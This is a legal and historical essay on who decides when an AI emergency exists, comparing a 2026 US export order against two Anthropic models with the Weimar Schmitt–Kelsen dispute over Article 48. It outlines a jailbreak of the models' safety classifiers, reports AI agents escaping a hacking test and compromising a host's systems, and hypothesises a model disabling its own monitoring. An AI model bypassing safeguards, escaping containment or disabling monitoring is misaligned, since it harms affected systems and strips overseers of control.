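# Who decides that an AI emergency exists: self-judging triggers for override powers

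## What an AI emergency power is, and the June 2026 order against Anthropic

An AI emergency power is a public official's legal authority to order an AI system slowed, restricted, suspended or shut down once a stated condition is met. The United States government used such a power on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted access to two new models from Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI systems. Within hours both models were offline for every customer worldwide. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick judged that the legal condition was met and also signed the order. Lawyers have argued for most of a century over whether the same official should both judge the condition and issue the order.

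### From release to withdrawal and back

Anthropic released the two models on 9 June. They share one underlying system, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive security work. It released Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. A jailbreak is a way round such safeguards.

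On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic and the supplier of much of its computing, called administration officials about a jailbreak that its researchers had found. Axios' hour-by-hour account, *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), reports that at least five other companies also called. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" that the callers did not describe. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m.

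Lutnick wrote that, "until further notice", Anthropic must apply for a licence before exporting either model to any destination or to any "foreign person" anywhere. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report. American export law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's foreign staff.

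The order would have let American users keep their access, but Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, and Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that allowed a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5, but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he kept the right to "reevaluate and adjust" the terms and to change the list at any time. The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in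 over 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

### Two accounts of the bypass

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, publicly gave the government's side the next day. He wrote that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks said the jailbreak opened up the "operability of a cyber weapon". *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes this description alongside the company's version. Senior officials called the controls a last resort, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). Nolan also cites a report by the news site Semafor that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the same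 jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had for this suspicion, and Anthropic said that officials had never raised it.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that same Friday, described a much smaller problem. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which involved asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It said the vulnerabilities found this way were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. After two more weeks of testing, Anthropic reported that several weaker models had found the same flaws. It also disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the first statement had not mentioned. Every other model Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku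 4.5, could write that code too.

Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, argued in the opinion piece *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the two accounts cannot both be true and that nothing public shows which one is. The second claim is stronger than the first, because both sides agree that officials asked Anthropic to take the model down and that Anthropic argued instead that the bypass was trivial. They disagree about how bad the bypass was.

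The available evidence on that narrower point leans towards Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the response seemed far out of line with the report's contents, and more than 80 security specialists signed an open letter supporting the company. Anthropic says that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. However, Moussouris got the report from Anthropic, which also ran the comparison with other models. The officials who spoke in June and July did not offer any tests of their own.

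### What came out later

The Commerce Department sent its letter privately, and outsiders had to guess at its legal basis for four days, until Bloomberg published a copy on 16 June. *The Law of Stop*, written in October by the law professor Oren Perez (2026), still mistakenly calls the directive unpublished and its basis unstated.

Lutnick relied on two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, section 744.22 of the export regulations, lets the Commerce Department tell a company that it needs a licence if there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes using either provision to restrict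 access to an AI model as novel. For years the department had advised companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export.

Press reports differ on whether Lutnick gave a reason. Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions, while Karen Freifeld of Reuters, who had also seen the letter, reported that he warned of an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. Both reports could be right if Lutnick stated the conclusion that the regulation requires but not the facts supporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reads the letter the same way and points out that he never explained which military-intelligence uses the models enabled. Mayer Brown, however, thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give the finding some factual basis in the public record, though it knows of no precedent for extending such a finding to all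 foreigners worldwide.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control arm, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks". Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, as S&P Global (2026) reported. He did not produce the evaluation. The letter and its legal grounds are now public, but not the specific finding, including what the evaluators tested before 5:21 on that Friday afternoon and what result they would have counted as acceptable.

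### The basic terms

An *override power* is legal authority to order an AI system slowed, restricted, suspended or shut down against the wishes of whoever runs it. Congress has passed no law creating one specifically for AI, although members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme for testing new models and stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing. In the absence of a dedicated power, an export rule served as one in June.

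The *trigger* is the condition that must be met before anyone may use the power. Under section 744.22, it is an unacceptable risk of diversion. The *holder* is the person or body that may then use the power, here the Commerce Department acting through its Secretary. The *determination* is the formal decision that the trigger is met, which Lutnick made in the letter itself.

A trigger is *self-judging* when the holder of the power also decides whether the conditions for using it are met, with little or no outside check. The June trigger comes close to a pure case. Kessler told the committee that Commerce can issue letters of this kind without the approval of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which also review ordinary applications for export licences. Commerce also decided when to ease the order. Lutnick wrote on 26 June, "I have determined that appropriate safeguards are in place",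 as quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

Under this arrangement, outsiders cannot rule out a bad motive, even where there is none. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over contract terms. Sacks denied that this was connected to the June order, but outsiders cannot check his denial without a published finding.

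A self-judging holder can determine that an emergency exists when none does (a *false alarm*) or fail to recognize one that does exist (a *miss*). If Anthropic described the bypass correctly, the June order was probably a false alarm. If Sacks did, leaving Fable 5 online would have been a miss. The lifting of the controls does not show which account is correct, because a patched model would have come back online under either.

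Perez describes an event from the following month that looks more like a missed emergency, since no official ordered anything to stop. About 1,200 OpenAI agents, AI systems acting on their own, got out onto the open internet during a test of their hacking skills. Some 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took another four days to trace it to its own agents.

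### Four questions inside "who decides?"

Anthropic never objected to an override power as such. Two days before the order, Amodei had called for compulsory testing of frontier models by qualified third parties, and the company's 12 June statement accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent statutory process. The dispute was over who decides, which involves four separate questions.

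The factual questions in June were what Amazon's technique could extract from Fable 5 and whether anyone hostile had used it. Both were matters for testing. CAISI had the staff to run such tests, and Amazon and Anthropic had each run their own. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, including which evaluations his decision was based on and who had carried them out (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

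People who agree on every test result can still disagree about whether the facts meet the threshold. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two ways of setting it. Under an incremental-risk approach, a model warrants control only if it adds materially to what an adversary can already do with other tools. Under a capability-based approach, a dangerous ability is enough, even if other tools offer it too. The bypass as Anthropic describes it fails the incremental test but might pass the capability test, so a determination that is sound under one approach can be a false alarm under the other.

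The two sides also seem to have been measuring different things. An administration official told Axios that other models posed no comparable threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set, which is a claim about the underlying system's maximum capability. Anthropic talked about what the bypass had actually unlocked. "Unacceptable risk" could refer to either, and Hoefer notes that there is no published standard for which test results should lead to which restrictions.

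Someone has to decide whether an emergency exists before the dispute about it is settled, and that first decision has consequences even if it is wrong. Lutnick made that decision less than a day after Amazon's call. Hoefer, who is even-handed about the episode, points out that nobody can take back a capability once it has spread, so a government that waits for certainty may act too late.

Hardly anyone could have overruled the June order in time. Anthropic could apply for a licence, but only from the department that had issued the order. The House members could ask questions. President Trump could have reversed his Secretary, and Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026) reports that he said in an interview published on 19 June that he did not see Anthropic as a national-security threat. But the controls on Fable 5 stayed for another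 eleven days. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* records that the company dropped the case once access returned, so the suit ended without a ruling on the order.

### Authority, evidence and whose knowledge counts

Perez instead distinguishes four elements of interrupting a system: the authority to do it (who may stop what), the evidence that justifies it, which he calls the epistemic trigger, *epistemic standing* (whose knowledge counts when someone makes or reviews the decision), and what it is physically possible to interrupt. The last element explains why the June order affected all users although it banned only some. Anthropic could shut off access for everyone but not for foreigners alone, so it withdrew access for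 everyone.

Standing is the most useful addition because it shows that decision-makers learn the facts only from people they listen to. Amazon's researchers had standing with the administration on the night of 11 June. Anthropic's engineers, who knew the model best and also had the most to lose from a shutdown, had very little until the daily meetings that followed the order. The outside specialists wrote their open letter two days after the models became unavailable.

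Perez's simplest example is the red stop button beside an escalator. The danger is visible, anyone may press the button, and nobody needs special knowledge. In February 2026, at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, a man was caught in the steps for more than twenty minutes while riders walked past, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. Giving everyone the authority and standing to stop the escalator did not ensure that anyone would do so promptly. It also invites false alarms, and a needless stop can throw other riders off their feet.

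Misses may be the more common failure with AI. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm and found that in about 80 per cent of them nobody stopped the system. Many of those incidents were too small to count as emergencies, so the figure is not a rate of misses. Still, a remedy that only restrains the holder is incomplete, because it does not address misses.

### Four remedies

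An automatic indicator starts the legal effect when a measurable quantity or event meets a threshold fixed in advance, so nobody has to make a judgment at the time. Under independent certification, a body that neither holds the power nor gains from its use decides whether the trigger is met. A dual-key trigger is met only when two separate bodies agree that it is. Under judicial review, the holder of the power decides, and a court can examine the decision afterwards.

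## The Weimar dispute over who guards the constitution

The best-known argument over self-judging triggers took place in Germany between 1929 and 1932, in the last years of the Weimar Republic. The constitution let the president take emergency measures when public order was in serious danger, and left him to decide when that was. Two jurists disagreed about whether anyone should be able to overrule him. Carl Schmitt thought the president should have the last word and courts should stay out. Hans Kelsen, who had helped draft Austria's 1920 constitution and had sat on its constitutional court, wanted a similar court for Germany. In October 1932 a tribunal in Leipzig ruled on an emergency decree, with Schmitt as one of the government's lawyers.

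### Article 48

Article 48 gave the president emergency powers under two separate triggers (English text in German History in Documents and Images, *The Weimar Constitution (August 11, 1919)*). Under paragraph 1, he could use the armed forces against any German state that failed to fulfil its duties under the constitution or national law. Under paragraph 2, he could take whatever measures were necessary to restore public order and security if these were "seriously disturbed or endangered". For that purpose he could temporarily suspend seven basic rights, including personal liberty, free speech, freedom of assembly and property.

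The two paragraphs call for different kinds of judgment. Showing that a state has broken a legal duty means identifying the duty and proving the breach, which courts do routinely. Deciding whether disorder is serious, or whether order is endangered even though nothing has happened yet, depends on a forecast and on how much disorder one will tolerate.

On paper, the president faced several checks. The chancellor or a minister had to countersign each decree, but the president appointed and dismissed the chancellor. Under paragraph 3, the president had to inform the Reichstag, the national parliament, of his measures without delay, and the Reichstag could have them revoked. A two-thirds majority of the Reichstag could also ask the voters to remove him. If the voters refused, the president gained a new term and the Reichstag faced an election.

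The constitution also called for a statute to set out the details of Article 48. The Reichstag never passed one, and Górnisiewicz (2021), in *Dispute over the Guardian of the Constitution*, notes that this made the article easier to stretch. A statute could have defined serious disorder, required the president to publish his evidence, or set an expiry date for each decree.

Friedrich Ebert, the first president and a Social Democrat, soon stretched the article beyond unrest such as riots, using it in 1922 against speculation in foreign currency. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Article 48* counts 63 uses in 1923 and 1924, mostly against economic dangers, and notes that Ebert gave the powers back after a short time each time. When the former field marshal Paul von Hindenburg succeeded him in 1925, "public order and security" already covered the economy.

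### How the parliamentary check failed

Heinrich Brüning, who became chancellor in 1930, had no majority for his budget. On 16 July the Reichstag rejected his bill to cover the deficit by 256 votes to 193, and Hindenburg put a modified version into force by decree under Article 48. Two days later the Reichstag voted by 236 to 221 to revoke the decree. Brüning then had Hindenburg dissolve the Reichstag and reissue the measures, again in modified form, according to Weimarer Republik's *July 1930*. The manoeuvre was expected. Time's *Hindenburg into Dictator*, an American report from that month, describes deputies shouting Brüning down as he read out the order and explains how the president could dissolve the chamber and then decree the budget again.

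The first decree may not have been lawful. *Passersby Read Election Posters for Various Parties Campaigning for the Reichstag Election*, from German History in Documents and Images, calls it unconstitutional because the Reichstag had just rejected the same proposals. But lawyers were still arguing in 1933 about whether a decree could replace a parliamentary vote on the budget, according to *Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933* (Schneider, 1953), a history of Hitler's Enabling Act.

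The check failed because the president could also dissolve the Reichstag under Article 25. The Deutsches Historisches Museum's *Öffentliche Sicherheit und Ordnung* notes that dissolution allowed him to fend off any demand to withdraw his emergency measures. Nobody could revoke the measures until a new Reichstag met, and if it voted the same way, it risked being dissolved too.

After that, the threat of dissolution was usually enough to keep the Reichstag from repealing decrees. The Nazis had won 18% of the vote in the September 1930 election, and the democratic parties had good reason to fear another one. When Hindenburg signed more austerity decrees in December, the Social Democrats voted against repealing them because repeal could have led to another dissolution, according to Weimarer Republik's *December 1930*. The Reichstag's own index, Reichstagsprotokolle, records that the motions failed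 by 292 votes to 254. The Reichstag's silence over later decrees is therefore weak evidence that its members believed an emergency existed.

On 12 September 1932, the Communists moved to repeal two new decrees, and Chancellor Franz von Papen responded by placing a dissolution order on the Reichstag president's desk, according to Weimarer Republik. Hindenburg's stated reason for the order was the danger that the Reichstag would demand the repeal of his decree. The power to demand repeal was a constitutional check on the president, and Hindenburg was now treating its use as grounds for removing the deputies who held it.

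Schneider's figures show how far decrees replaced legislation. The Reichstag passed 98 laws in 1930. In 1931 it passed 34, while President Hindenburg issued 42 emergency decrees, and in 1932 it passed 5 while he issued 60. Other published counts of the decrees are slightly higher, at 44 and 66. Ebert had also used Article 48 heavily, though at a lower rate. The two presidencies also differed in that the Reichstag kept legislating under Ebert, whereas by 1932 it had almost stopped. *Caricature of Heinrich Brüning (July 11, 1930)*, from German History in Documents and Images, explains that the constitution's framers had meant Article 48 for the rarest cases, but Hindenburg willingly renewed the emergency whenever Brüning needed it.

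### Schmitt's case for the president

Schmitt had published the core of his view in *Political Theology* (1922), which opens with the claim that the sovereign is whoever decides on the exception. He used "the exception" to mean a danger so extreme that ordinary law cannot deal with it. He argued that lawmakers cannot foresee such dangers and so cannot list them in a statute. A constitution can at most name the person who may act, and that person then decides both whether the emergency exists and what to do about it. If Schmitt was right, any power strong enough to meet a real emergency will have a self-judging trigger, so such a trigger is not a drafting mistake.

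Schmitt had a further reason for placing this power above the law. He believed that legal rules work only in a more or less normal situation, as Vinx explains in *The Guardian of the Constitution*, an English edition of the main texts. When normality breaks down, someone has to restore it before the rules can apply again, and a person bound by those rules may be unable to do so.

In 1924 Schmitt applied this thinking to Article 48. Paragraph 2 listed seven rights that the president could suspend, so the natural reading was that he had to respect all the others. Schmitt distinguished between suspending a right, after which every official may ignore it, and breaking it in a particular case on the president's direct order. He claimed that the list restricted only suspension. Vinx concludes in *Carl Schmitt and the Problem of Constitutional Guardianship* that this removed nearly every limit on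 the president's methods. Schmitt cited a member of the assembly that wrote the constitution, who thought that the article would permit the use of poison gas against public unrest.

Schmitt's *The Guardian of the Constitution* (1931) attacked Kelsen's proposal, published two years earlier, for a court that could strike down laws and government acts. Schmitt argued that when a law plainly contradicts the constitution, any ordinary judge can decline to apply it, so no special court is needed. More often, he thought, people disagree about what the constitution requires, because the rivals who wrote it compromised and left the hard points vague. A court that settles such a disagreement has no rule to apply and must make one, which is the legislature's job. He expected this to politicize the courts without bringing politics under the law.

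Schmitt pointed out that a criminal judge compares the facts of a case with an offence that the penal code has already defined, but Article 48 contained no comparable definition of an emergency. He also argued that courts work too slowly, since they review a measure after the event, whereas a president can act at any hour. He added the democratic objection that professional judges who are hard to dismiss would be an "aristocracy of the robe".

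Schmitt thought the Reichstag was no better, because the parties had captured it. Whichever coalition governed called its own position legal and treated serious opposition as a coup, while the opposition accused the coalition of the same. He believed the president, whom the whole people elected directly for seven years, could stand above this conflict and represent the unity of the state. He took the idea from Benjamin Constant, an early nineteenth-century French liberal who had described the constitutional monarch as a neutral power.

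### Kelsen's reply

Kelsen answered within the year in a review, *Who Ought to Be the Guardian of the Constitution?* He wrote that constitutional guarantees exist to keep the people who hold power within legal limits, and that those people are the last who should be entrusted with that check, because no one should be judge in their own cause. Schmitt had concentrated on the dangers of parliament, but the constitutional disputes of the time were above all about what the president and his government were doing under Article 48. Schmitt's theory left out the possibility that they were the ones breaking the constitution.

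Much of the review concerns the claim that courts cannot decide political questions. Kelsen pictured the law as a series of steps. The constitution authorises parliament to make statutes, and statutes authorise ministers to make regulations and judges to give judgments. At each step the official applies the rule above and makes the choices it leaves open. Lower steps leave less room for choice, but always some. A constitutional judge's decisions are therefore more political than those of a judge in a criminal trial, but only by degree.

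Doubt about the meaning of a rule therefore does not take a case outside a court's proper work. Kelsen thought that a court's work really begins with such doubt, since otherwise judges would only settle disputes about facts. He also pointed out that Schmitt had once agreed with him. In a 1912 book, Schmitt had argued that every court ruling contains an element of pure decision, yet he was now attacking constitutional courts by comparing them with an automatic kind of judging that he knew did not exist.

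Kelsen did not believe the president was neutral either. He argued that a hereditary monarch might stand above the parties because he does not owe them his throne, but a president wins office with their help, and the "whole people" behind him is only a majority, or sometimes the largest minority. Kelsen's experience in Austria supported this view, since the constitutional court there had come into conflict with the government, not with parliament.

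Kelsen knew that judges are influenced by politics. In 1929 he had suggested that parliament fill some of the court's seats according to party strength, so that party influence would be open and the expert members could concentrate on the law. He had also advised against writing vague ideals such as justice into a constitution, because a court enforcing them would gain far more power than anyone had intended. That advice is awkward for his side of the argument about Article 48, because "seriously disturbed or endangered" is also vague, and a court with the final say on it would also gain a great deal of power.

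Kelsen and Schmitt were closer in practical politics than in theory. Górnisiewicz notes that Kelsen supported a stronger presidency, presumably as a barrier against Nazism or civil war. But Kelsen rejected Schmitt's claim that the existing constitution already made the president its guardian.

### Prussia against the Reich

In 1932 Otto Braun, a Social Democrat, led the government of Prussia, Germany's largest state. His coalition lost its majority in the April election but stayed on as a caretaker because nobody else could win the votes to replace it. Shortly before the election, the outgoing majority had made a replacement harder to elect by requiring an absolute majority for a new prime minister.

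At the end of May Hindenburg dismissed Brüning and appointed Papen, an ultra-conservative who wanted the Nazis to tolerate his government. Papen's government dissolved the Reichstag and lifted a ban on the SA, the Nazi party's paramilitary force. Violence between Nazis and Communists increased, with serious bloodshed on 17 July in the Prussian town of Altona. On 20 July Papen removed all the Prussian ministers under a decree that Hindenburg had drawn up a few days before. The decree empowered Papen to replace them with federal commissioners.

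Hindenburg relied on both triggers. Under paragraph 2, he declared that the takeover was necessary to restore public order and security in Prussia. Under paragraph 1, he accused Prussia of violating its duties towards the Reich, the national state, but did not specify what it had done. Vinx says that Papen's government was as responsible for the disorder as the Prussian government, and that its real aim was to take control of Prussia from the Social Democrats. The Reichstag could not demand that the measures be revoked, because the new one had not yet been elected.

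Braun's ministers decided against armed resistance and sued. Their case went to the Staatsgerichtshof, a special tribunal that met at the supreme court in Leipzig to hear disputes between the Reich and the states. It was not the kind of constitutional court Kelsen wanted, and it had no general power to strike down laws. Baden and Bavaria also sued, fearing they might be next.

The hearings ran from 10 to 17 October. Schmitt described a country close to civil war, in which powerful organised parties each declared the others illegal. Someone had to decide which party really was illegal, and he argued that only a government independent of the parties could do so. He accepted that the court had a duty to protect the constitution by judicial means. But he held that its political protection belonged to the president, so the judges should not examine the substance of the president's decree.

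Prussia's lawyers, including the civil servant Arnold Brecht and the law professor Hans Peters, replied that legal rules exist precisely for difficult times. They argued that if the government could adapt the constitution to each situation, almost anything would be possible, and citizens could no longer predict what the state might do.

On 25 October the court rejected the paragraph 1 trigger, finding that Prussia had not violated any duty towards the Reich. It accepted the paragraph 2 trigger and held that the Reich could temporarily take over Prussia's executive power to protect public security. But it also held that paragraph 2 did not allow the president to permanently depose the ministers or absorb all the functions of a state government, because the constitution guaranteed each state a government of its own and a voice in the Reichsrat, the chamber that represented the states.

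Braun's ministers recovered their offices and the right to speak for Prussia in the Reichsrat, but the commissioners kept the administration and the police. Hindenburg's loss on the trigger that required proof of a breach made little practical difference, because the finding of danger was enough to keep his commissioners in place.

Neither jurist was satisfied with the ruling. Schmitt still thought the court should not have reviewed the decree. Kelsen thought the judges had deferred too much to the president by leaving in force the effects of a decree they themselves seemed to regard as unconstitutional. He also argued that the court should not let the president judge the facts, because the constitution gave it the whole dispute to decide and whether the facts satisfied Article 48 was itself a legal question. He mostly blamed the constitution, which had never created a proper system for deciding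 such cases.

### From Leipzig to 1933

Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933, and Hermann Göring became commissioner for the Prussian interior ministry, which controlled the police. According to Vinx, Joseph Goebbels joked that Papen had purged Prussia of republicans so carefully that the Nazis had nothing left to do there.

After an arsonist set fire to the Reichstag, Hindenburg signed another decree under paragraph 2 on 28 February. It suspended all seven listed rights and allowed the national government to take over the powers of any state that failed to keep order. Raithel and Strenge (2000), in *Die Reichstagsbrandverordnung*, call this a double authorisation, because the government could both take over a state and decide whether a takeover was necessary. The decree's stated purpose was defence against Communist violence, but officials soon used it against church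 groups and even opponents of vaccination.

The Leipzig judgment may have contributed to all this. The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus has argued that a ruling against the decree would have stripped Papen's rule of its appearance of legality and later made Hitler's seizure of power look more dubious. In the cabinet meeting of 28 February 1933, Hitler's interior minister also referred to an emergency decree for the Berlin region that Hindenburg had issued alongside the Prussian takeover.

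But the judgment was one cause among many, and probably not the largest. Six million Germans were out of work in January 1933. The Nazis had been the largest party since the previous summer, and Hindenburg made Hitler chancellor under his ordinary power of appointment, which didn't require an emergency. Raithel and Strenge find real continuities with the earlier decrees, but also a clear break in the Nazis' aims and their disregard for every limit. It is also impossible to know whether Papen would have handed back the Prussian police if he had lost. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, Article 48 weakened a republic already under extreme strain but did not destroy it alone.

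### How the two arguments hold up

Schmitt was right that no one could have written a complete list of emergencies into paragraph 2. He was also right that a government facing an armed rising cannot wait months for a court's permission. The Leipzig judgment came 97 days after the decree, and the commissioners ran Prussia in the meantime. The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule have since made the same point about speed on behalf of modern presidents.

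Neither point shows that the holder of the power should also have the final say on whether an emergency exists. If no rule can describe the emergency in advance, someone has to judge the particular case, but that could be a court, a parliament or some other body with nothing to gain. The need for speed is a good reason to let the president act first, but not to prevent others from reviewing his decision a month later, when there is time to look at the evidence.

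Schmitt's argument against courts also applies to the president. If settling an unclear constitutional question means making policy, then a president who settles it is making policy too. Vinx presses this objection, and adds that Schmitt gave the president the same uncritical trust that earlier liberals had given parliament. Schmitt's case then depends on whether the president is neutral. Hindenburg was plainly a party to the conflict, since he had just replaced a centrist chancellor with Papen and signed a decree that removed Papen's main opponents from office.

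Kelsen had not quite predicted this, because he expected a president to favour the parties that had elected him. Hindenburg won re-election in April 1932 largely on the votes of Social Democrats and Catholics who wanted to keep Hitler out, and three months later he deposed a Social Democratic government. His own political preferences made him partial, and a rule against party ties would not have covered them.

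Schmitt also wanted emergency rule to remain separate from normal government, but by 1932 the president was issuing twelve decrees for every law the Reichstag passed. When whoever holds emergency powers also decides when an emergency begins and ends, the separation depends entirely on that person's restraint. Ebert had shown some restraint, but nothing in Article 48 required his successor to do the same.

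Kelsen's argument holds up better, though it establishes less than it may seem to. By showing that all legal decisions are partly political, he answered the charge that courts should not decide political questions. But he also gave up the most familiar reason for trusting courts, which is that they only apply the law. The remaining reason is that they are independent, since the judge did not issue the decree and does not gain from it. This holds only if the actual court is independent, and politicians can change that. Kelsen lost his own seat on the Austrian court after a constitutional reform in 1929. In Leipzig the judges knew that the president himself was responsible for carrying out their judgment.

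The Prussian case gives each man some support. On paragraph 1, the judges looked for a breach of duty and found none, so at least part of an emergency decree was open to ordinary legal reasoning, contrary to what Schmitt had told them. On paragraph 2, they upheld temporary control of Prussia even though Papen had helped to cause the disorder that justified it by lifting the ban on the SA. This is only one judgment, but it suggests that courts will resist more firmly when the trigger in a law is the breach of a stated duty than when it is a danger. The "unacceptable risk" behind the June 2026 order against Anthropic is a danger, like the trigger in paragraph 2.

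### Who guards the guardian?

Kelsen's principle that no one may judge their own cause also counts against his own constitutional court, which decides how far its powers reach whenever someone disputes its jurisdiction. A second body could supervise the court, but then someone would have to decide whether that body had overstepped. For any decision to be final, and to come quickly enough in an emergency, some body must be left to judge its own powers. A follower of Schmitt can therefore argue that self-judging is unavoidable and that we can only choose who does it. A president who can act at once and must answer to voters may then look like a more sensible choice than slow, unelected judges.

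The problem of enforcement strengthens this objection. Frederick Schauer, a legal philosopher, observes in The New Rambler Review's *Guarding the Guardians* that courts depend on soldiers, marshals and cooperative officials to carry out their rulings, and that Kelsen was too quick to assume obedience. Schauer's example is President Eisenhower, who sent troops to Little Rock, Arkansas, to enforce school desegregation rulings that he considered premature or mistaken. If he had refused, the Supreme Court would have had no troops of its own to send. This reasoning ultimately implies that the final guardian is whoever commands the armed forces, whatever the constitution provides.

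The best answer is to stop looking for a final guardian. 3:16 AM's *Lars Vinx, The Guardian of the Constitution* quotes Kelsen's view that a constitution should divide power among several bodies "for the purpose of the mutual exercise of control", rather than to isolate them from one another. The regress objection assumes that each guardian answers only to the one above, but under divided power the bodies check each other, and each has the final say on only some matters. A court can annul a decree, but it cannot issue one or command the police. Parliament can rewrite the law that the court applies, and the government has to carry out the court's rulings.

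Dividing power also changes what a body gains by being wrong. A president who declares a false alarm acquires the power to rule by decree, but a court gains no such power by wrongly finding that there is no emergency, so it has less reason to deceive itself. The court's mistake may still be disastrous, and dividing power does nothing in itself to prevent it.

Dividing emergency power works only if the body under control cannot disable the one that controls it, and Weimar failed to meet this condition. Article 48 let the president act and the Reichstag revoke his measures. But the president could also dissolve the Reichstag, and after July 1930 the division of power existed only on paper. West Germany later drew the lesson, and its constitution's emergency rules leave it to parliament to determine that an emergency exists.

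Enforcement remains the harder part of the objection. Górnisiewicz doubts that any institutional safeguard can hold once a mass movement has organised against the constitution, and he is probably right about Germany in early 1933. The position was less hopeless in October 1932. Papen's government had sent lawyers to Leipzig to defend the decree when it could have ignored the case, and Hindenburg cared about appearing to act within the law. A president who defies a court has to do it openly, and he needs civil servants and police officers to go along with him. Some may refuse once judges have ruled the order illegal.

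## How the wording of a law lets the holder judge its own trigger

Article 48 made a state's breach of duty a condition of the president's power, so the judges in Leipzig could reject the charge that Prussia had committed one. Anyone who reviews an emergency order starts from the condition in the law, and a few words there can change the question from whether something happened to whether the official thought it happened.

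### Four ways to write a trigger

A law might let a minister shut down an AI model that has disabled its own monitoring. In the most self-judging version, she may act whenever she "considers it necessary" to deal with such a threat, so the legal condition is her opinion. A company that sues must show that she did not really hold that opinion or that she acted in bad faith. Proving that the monitoring worked all along is not enough, because she may have sincerely believed otherwise.

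If the holder of a power may act when she "determines that" a model has disabled its monitoring, the condition for acting is her formal decision that this has happened. A court can check that she made the decision, followed the required steps and had some evidence. How closely it reviews the decision beyond that depends on how much deference, or weight, it gives her judgment.

The words "has reasonable grounds to believe" require the holder to have evidence that would persuade a sensible person, not just a sincere belief, and a court can ask to see that evidence. But an order based on evidence that was good at the time stays lawful even if the monitoring later turns out to have been working.

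The least self-judging wording makes the power depend on a fact, such as "if a model has disabled its monitoring". A court can then decide for itself whether that happened. If the model had not disabled its monitoring, the minister's order was unlawful, however good the evidence looked when the minister acted.

If a law requires that an emergency actually exist, an official who bears the legal risk of every reasonable mistake may wait for proof and miss a real emergency. For a danger that develops within hours, "reasonable grounds" is probably the better wording, because an official can judge the strength of her evidence at the time but cannot know what investigators will find a month later.

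The wording also matters less if nobody can enforce it. Article 48 made its trigger a matter of fact, but in practice Hindenburg decided for himself whether it had been met. During the Second World War, British judges accepted a minister's honest belief as sufficient under a regulation that required "reasonable cause to believe".

A law can state its trigger as a fact and still use a word that calls for an opinion. The export rule behind the June 2026 order against Anthropic refers to an "unacceptable risk", not to a risk that the Commerce Department considers unacceptable. But acceptability can't be measured, so applying the rule still depends on the department's opinion.

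Lawmakers also have to choose how likely or how far advanced the danger must be. In the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), for example, Baroness Neville-Jones proposed changing a cybersecurity bill's definition of an "incident" from events "capable of having" an adverse effect to events "likely to have" one. Almost any software fault is capable of causing harm, so her version would have covered far fewer events without changing who decides.

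### "Which it considers necessary": the dispute in trade law

Lawyers know the term "self-judging" best from a dispute over Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty that the World Trade Organization (WTO) now administers. Under paragraph (b), a country may set aside its trade commitments to take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must relate to nuclear materials, relate to trade in arms and military supplies, or occur "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

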